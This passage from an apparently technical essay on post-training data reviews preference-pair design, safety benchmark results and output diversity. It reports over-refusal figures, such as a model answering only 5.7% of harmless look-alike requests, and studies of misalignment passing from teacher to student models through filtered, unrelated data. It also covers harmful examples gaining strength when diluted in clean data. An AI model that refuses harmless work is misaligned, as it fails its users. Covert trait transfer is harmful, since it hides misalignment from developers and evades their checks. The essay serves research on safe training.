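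The Olmo team found that adding more pairs could lower scores. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving. The team therefore tuned dataset size as it would the learning rate and picked the size that gave the best balance. Because it trained for one pass over the data, a larger set also meant more updates, so the declines may come more from training too long on this kind of contrast than from the additional data. The benefit may also run out early because every pair of this type contrasts the same two models, including their irrelevant habits.

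The topics of the prompts were a poor guide too. The team combined 50,000 pairs from a general mixture with 50,000 from one domain at a time, and adding code prompts lowered scores on code benchmarks. A prompt about code doesn't guarantee a pair that contrasts good code with bad. In some of the Code-Preference-Pairs examples, both programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more commentary, so a student can learn to write more of it. A developer who wants better code should probably check what differs between the two responses before adding more prompts.

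### The gap, or the quality of the chosen response?

Geng and colleagues argue that the gap between the two responses does most of the work, an idea they call delta learning. A model can improve, they say, by learning to prefer a weak response to an even weaker one. The clearest evidence comes from using the same responses in two ways. The first three rows below are from their experiments, averaged over eight tests, and the last is from the Olmo team, averaged over ten:

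| Student | Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Before | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weaker models | Still worse responses | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weaker models | Still worse responses | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The student itself | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
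| Olmo 3 7B, after SFT | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

Every student got worse when trained to imitate the chosen responses but improved when trained to prefer them to worse ones, though the gains in the second and third rows are small. Swapping the labels in the third row lowered the average to 63.2, so it matters which response is preferred, not just that the student gets additional training.

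Preference tuning can also push a trait far beyond its level in the training data. In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on responses with three headings cut this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses preferred over two-heading ones raised it to 81, because the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B averaged 57.2 on 11 tests. Training it on pairs with a Qwen2.5-3B response labelled as better than a Qwen2.5-1.5B response raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's own preference data. Tülu 3's data was made using models of around 70 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings. Generating the Qwen pairs took about 6% as much compute as generating Tülu 3's data and required no judge.

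They then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap grew to about 0.55, but larger gaps brought no further improvement. The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to roughly the student's own level and very little beyond it. The student got worse when trained on pairs in which the 72-billion-parameter model's response was chosen over the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model's. The probability of both responses fell during this training, as in the second numerical example above. Since both were much better than anything the student would write, the student may have been unlearning good behaviour.

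A simplified model helps explain why weak pairs can work. In this model, a perfect classifier is a direction in space, and the cosine of any other classifier's angle to that direction represents its accuracy. Suppose the student's cosine is 0.8 and two teachers have 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating either teacher would pull the student away from the right direction. But the first teacher's unit vector minus the second's has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along the right direction, so moving the student along this difference can help. The difference also contains the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, these are mostly unrelated to the student's errors and do little damage at first, but they add up if training continues, which fits the Olmo team's finding that the best number of pairs is limited.

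The Olmo team also found by accident that the gap matters. For its non-reasoning model, it updated the UltraFeedback process with better models in the pool and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The trained model averaged 55.4, no better than with the previous generation's preference data (55.5), because nearly all the responses were now good and the pairs had little contrast. Including weak models in each comparison raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. Pairs from the two Qwen models alone gave 57.6, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 60.4, though about two thirds of that last gain came from one reasoning test.

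Pan and colleagues disagree about what matters most. They gave each UltraFeedback prompt five responses of different quality, according to a reward model, and trained the same Tülu 3 SFT model that Geng and colleagues used. With the best response as the chosen one, making the rejected response worse raised the AlpacaEval score only from 33.6 to 36.5. With the worst response as the rejected one, improving the chosen response raised it from 25.8 to 36.5. The second comparison is unfair by itself, because a better chosen response also widens the gap. So they varied the two separately, measuring both in reward-model points:

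| What changed | What stayed about the same | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen quality, −5.15 to −2.98 | Gap, about 3.5 | 24.3 to 33.0 |
| Chosen quality, −6.59 to −3.56 | Gap, about 1.4 | 21.3 to 28.4 |
| Gap, 1.92 to 3.54 | Chosen responses | 31.6 to 33.0 |
| Gap, 1.34 to 4.51 | Chosen responses | 28.4 to 29.2 |

This is strong evidence that the chosen response matters for chat. The effects on GSM8K were much smaller, at most 2.8 points.

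Their theory leaves more room for the gap than their conclusion suggests. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $p_w$ and $p_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$p_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left( \frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta} p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Pan and colleagues take this to mean that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become, but the formula allows a model to go beyond its examples, as the one with 81 headings did. Suppose that 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones include an arithmetic check, and that the reference model's responses include one half the time. If the responses differ in nothing else and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best model under this formula includes the check over 99.9% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum.

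The two sets of results may be compatible. If the lower-quality chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' test were worse than the student's own, delta learning also predicts that better chosen responses would help. And if even the smallest quality gaps in that test were past the point where Geng and colleagues' curve flattens, widening them should do little. The published numbers are not enough to check either condition, because one team measured quality with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o.

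An experiment to settle this would need to score the student's own responses on the same scale as the pairs, then vary the quality of the chosen responses and their gap from the rejected ones independently, both above and below the student's level. The tests should include mathematics and code, since AlpacaEval relies on a judge. If raising the quality of the chosen responses still helped well above the student's level, with the gap fixed, delta learning would be wrong about where the benefit stops.

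A sharper test would be to train the Olmo student with DPO, using Qwen3 32B's traces as the chosen responses and the student's own as the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues show that when the chosen responses are fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones, DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses, at least for small $\beta$. In their experiments the two gave similar AlpacaEval scores, 37.6 and 35.8. SFT on Qwen3 32B's traces hurt the Olmo student, so DPO on these pairs should hurt it too. If delta learning is right, DPO should help, because Qwen3 32B is 13 points better than the student. The Olmo team's existing result doesn't settle the question, since its pairs had strong chosen responses as well as a large gap. It does show that a student can still learn from a teacher through preference training after imitation has stopped working.

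### When on-policy pairs are better

Pairs made from the student's own responses train it on the mistakes it makes. In *Tulu 3*, including such responses worked better than using only other models' responses. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the rejected responses with the student's own, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor. Replacing 20% instead of 10% brought no further improvement.

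The benefit depends on the student. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's responses (off-policy) or the model's own (on-policy) in each round. One preference model labelled all the pairs. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
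|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama, which Meta had already post-trained heavily, did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, did best with other models' responses in the first round and its own in the second. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, gained almost nothing from either source. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with off-policy pairs in every comparison.

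Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, a weak model rarely writes a good response, so it learns little from choosing between two of its own attempts and needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, the model can write good responses, and quality matters more than variety. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs of Llama-3 responses, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In the second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data.

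The UltraFeedback pairs may have helped in the first round because of their larger quality gaps rather than their variety. UltraFeedback's responses come from strong and weak models, while two samples from Llama-3 are likely to be close in quality. Delta learning could therefore explain the result just as well as variety. A comparison with the quality gap held fixed would separate the two explanations.

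The paper's practical test doesn't depend on which explanation is right. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two responses from the student with each of two off-policy responses. If the student's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the rule is to use on-policy pairs. Before any preference training, the student's responses won 62% for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test gave the right choice for all three. It failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when Zephyr's responses won 58% of the comparisons but off-policy pairs then added 8.5 points and on-policy pairs 5.5.

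## Effects on safety, values and the variety of outputs

Most of the experiments so far measured whether a model can solve problems or give answers that a judge rates highly. A data mixture can raise those scores and still make a model more likely to help with harmful requests, more biased or more repetitive.

### Training without safety data

OpenThoughts3 has no safety examples, and OpenThinker3-7B, the model trained on it, averages 31.6 on six safety tests in *Olmo 3*. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averages 65.8 after SFT on Dolci, which includes about 90,000 safety rows. The two models also have different base models, teachers and chat data, so the safety rows may not account for the whole difference.

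A better comparison is between OpenThinker3-7B and its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Higher scores are better on every test:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker3-7B | Olmo 3 7B, after reasoning SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 80.1 | 26.7 | 67.8 |
| WildGuard, adversarial requests | 87.5 | 48.8 | 90.2 |
| DoAnythingNow, a well-known jailbreak | 59.0 | 1.8 | 19.3 |
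| WildJailbreak, harmful requests refused | 13.4 | 0.3 | 23.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| XSTest, harmful requests and harmless look-alikes | 93.8 | 59.5 | 91.6 |
| Safety average | 73.4 | 31.6 | 65.8 |

(The average includes one more test, TrustLLM. The Qwen average comes from applying the team's formula to the separate scores.)

Training on OpenThoughts3 cut the Qwen model's safety score by more than half, although nothing in the data was meant to teach harmful behaviour. Its bias score on ambiguous questions about social groups also worsened, from 6.8 to 11.3. These results are good evidence that a narrow mixture can undo earlier safety training. They are weaker evidence that adding safety examples would have prevented the damage, because the comparison didn't include the same model trained on OpenThoughts3 with such examples added.

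Reasoning before answering may account for some of the fall. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares the two modes with the weights unchanged. Turning reasoning on raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%, but the rate rose by less than three points for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. An effect of that size could explain only a small part of OpenThinker3's 42-point drop.

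### How much safety data, and at what cost?

These results don't show how many safety examples a mixture needs. LIMA's 13 were too few, and the benefit could level off anywhere between 13 and Dolci's 90,000. The Olmo team added safety data to its small base set but published only capability scores for that run. A useful experiment would keep the rest of the mixture constant, vary the number of safety examples from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and test each model on both harmful and harmless requests.

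Testing harmless requests matters because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. When the Olmo team compared its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with other developers' models, K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, had the highest safety average, 88.5. It refused 99.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless requests written to resemble them. This failure is hard to see in the average because the harmless requests make up only half of one of the six tests.

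Dolci's safety data doesn't seem to have caused this problem in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which answered 99.1% of the harmless requests. The 32-billion-parameter non-reasoning model was more cautious after SFT, refusing 83.5% of the harmful requests and answering 86.9% of the harmless ones. After preference training, it refused only 51.5% of the harmful requests and answered 99.6% of the harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a developer weighs answering harmful requests against refusing harmless ones.

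Safety scores can also change without new safety data. When the Olmo team extended reinforcement learning for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it reused the same prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. The model's safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Its refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmful requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. The reason is unclear, but the change means that a developer can't infer a model's safety from the number of safety examples in its SFT set.

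### Preference pairs from several models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested whether the origin of preference pairs affects safety. They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then applied DPO with 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the responses came from, and gave each resulting model 100 harmful prompts. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the worst of five ratings.

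These are the percentages of successful attacks, so lower is better:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human favourite in the original dataset | The student's own | 64 | 68 | 57 |
| From GPT-4o | The student's own | 56 | 66 | 54 |
| From a larger open model | The student's own | 50 | 68 | 55 |
| Best from six models | Worst from the six | 26 | 40 | 28 |
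| Best from eleven models | Worst from the eleven | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original human-labelled pair | Original human-labelled pair | 27 | 41 | 26 |
| Best of the student's own | Worst of the student's own | 16 | 29 | 14 |

In *More is Less*, every student was safest when it learned only from its own responses. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, each student's average over five benchmarks varied by at most two points across the types of training pairs, and self-generated pairs did about as well as the rest. These results hardly support the claim in the abstract that multi-model pairs improve general performance.

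The first three rows exaggerate the harm of using several models. In those rows, Wang and colleagues assumed that the outside response was better, while a reward model chose the best and worst responses for the student-only pairs. The fair comparison is among the three methods that used the reward model, which had attack rates of 14%, 22% and 28%. The pool of eleven models also did better than the pool of six, so adding models did not steadily worsen the results.

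The ranking also depends partly on the measure. A cruder test counts an attack as successful if the response lacks a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". By that test, the average attack success rate was 54% for the student's own pairs and 36% for the pool of eleven. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better measure, since a response can be harmless without containing such a phrase, but the two measures disagree by a large margin.

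Wang and colleagues think that when the two responses in a preference pair come from different models, they are too easy to tell apart. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the student's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The student may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style rather than what makes a response safe. Once the loss is near zero, the DPO gradient is also small, so further training on those pairs changes the student little.

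This explanation is plausible but unproven. Matching the lengths of the responses in the pairs with human favourites lowered the attack rate for one student only from 51% to 49%. Cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%, and matching relevance left it at 53%. These tests didn't identify a shortcut, though the student may still be using one.

Olmo 3 is a partial counterexample. Each of its reasoning preference pairs contains one response from Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B, which should be easy to tell apart. Yet DPO on its preference data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety average from 65.8 to 67.7. Only about 6% of the prompts concern safety, and the team didn't test self-generated pairs, which might have done better. Still, the result shows that training on pairs from multiple models doesn't always make a model less safe.

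The student's own responses are a sensible first choice for safety data if a reliable filter screens them. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers reasoning models towards refusals and keeps the responses that a safety classifier accepts. Replacing one classifier with another gave nearly the same safety scores for Qwen3-4B, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a particular filter.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

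Student models copy visible habits from their teachers, so developers delete responses that mention the teacher's name. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that some traits can also pass through data unrelated to those traits. They call this subliminal learning and first described it in 2025.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a properly formatted sequence and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the results. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it. Training on numbers generated without the owl prompt had no such effect.

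More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The team made a GPT-4.1 teacher broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it solve school mathematics problems. They kept only reasoning traces with correct answers and no sign of misalignment. Despite this filtering, a student trained on the traces gave misaligned answers to about 8% of unrelated, neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

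The effect occurs only when teacher and student start from the same model or from models that behave very similarly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed traits to each other, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano did not, despite their similar names. This suggests that the numbers contained no hidden reference to owls, since any capable student should have been able to learn from one.

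Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this condition. For a squared-error loss, the argument is short. Suppose teacher and student both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes a small training step $\varepsilon \Delta_T$ that gives it a trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how a small change in the parameters changes the model's outputs on some set of inputs. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J \Delta_T$. A gradient step that makes the student imitate those outputs goes in the direction

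$$\Delta_S \propto J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \propto \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's step, and almost always moves at least slightly along it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student had started from different parameters than the teacher, their outputs would also differ for other reasons, and the argument would fail. The theorem covers only a small step, so it doesn't predict how strongly a student will pick up a trait in real training.

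Later work has reproduced the effect, but only in some models and training setups. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It appeared in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

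The effect also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The lower rate without the prompt offers limited reassurance, since developers often use the same prompt format in training and deployment.

The evidence in that paper does not fully support its title. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA explains the GPT-4.1 results, which include the misaligned students. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier trained without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a different explanation, that the student learns an internal direction corresponding to the teacher's trait, but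 its experiments also use LoRA.

Two other follow-ups suggest that testing a student only for its teacher's exact trait could miss some of what is passed on. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up traits related to the teacher's. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which passed traits down a chain of models, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

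The risk is probably low for most open mixtures. Olmo 3, for example, learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whose starting models differ from its own. The risk is higher when a developer trains a model on the outputs of its own earlier versions, as with the self-generated safety data that worked best in *More is Less*. I think developers can still use such data, but the risk is a reason to check the earlier version for bad behaviour first.

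### Diluting harmful examples

A few harmful examples can matter even in a large, mostly clean mixture. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of harmful examples that do little on their own. The percentage of harmful rows is therefore an unreliable measure of risk. It is safer to remove such examples where possible and to run safety tests on a model trained on the final mixture, since tests on the separate sources could miss the problem.

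### SFT makes outputs less varied

A pretrained model can continue a story in many ways, while a fine-tuned one tends to return to a few. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this by training six models on Alpaca. They sampled several responses to each prompt and scored how much the wording overlapped, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Stories, before SFT | Stories, after SFT | Short prompts, before SFT | Short prompts, after SFT |
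|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap among outputs rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories, probably because earlier post-training had already narrowed its outputs. Quality also rose, so the lost variety probably included some bad writing.

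Klypa and Cherednichenko suggest two causes: the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. To counter both, they changed the loss to give more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly and to make the model less overconfident. On short prompts, this cut Llama's overlap from 44.5 to 20.9, while its quality score fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 out of 5.

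The data was the same in both cases, so the loss of variety is partly a result of the training method. The study did not vary the size of the dataset or the number of sources, so it doesn't show whether a larger or more diverse mixture would keep outputs more varied. That seems plausible if part of the problem is that rare patterns are neglected, but more data from one teacher model might only reinforce that model's tendencies.

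### Do shared teachers make models alike?

Different models can also give similar responses to the same prompt. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models from many developers 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses per model to each one. They measured similarity by comparing the responses' embeddings, where a score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some identical phrases in a product description.

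Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a good baseline. The original study used responses to unrelated prompts as its comparison, and those are bound to look different. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, even when their ideas differ. Among same-prompt pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8, the threshold for near-repetition. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. It is hard to judge how unusual the remaining similarity is without human answers to the same prompts.

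When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses still compared time to a river. However, time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and changing the prompt alone made responses more varied.

Shared teachers may cause this similarity, but neither study tests this. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text only as possibilities. Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Feuer and Hegde found that students closely copy a teacher's formatting, and most of the open post-training responses released in 2025 came from a few Chinese models. Models could also be alike because they were pretrained on much of the same web text, which often compares time to a river. To separate these causes, a team could train students from two unrelated base models on identical prompts, first with one shared teacher and then with a different teacher for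 each student. If shared teachers matter, the students should be more alike when they share a teacher.

Preference labels may narrow outputs further. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each of many responses and response pairs. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed about which of two similarly good responses they preferred. A developer who uses one judge to label every pair could therefore train a model towards that judge's preferences on questions where people's values or tastes differ. The study did not train models on the judges' labels, so the size of this effect is unknown.
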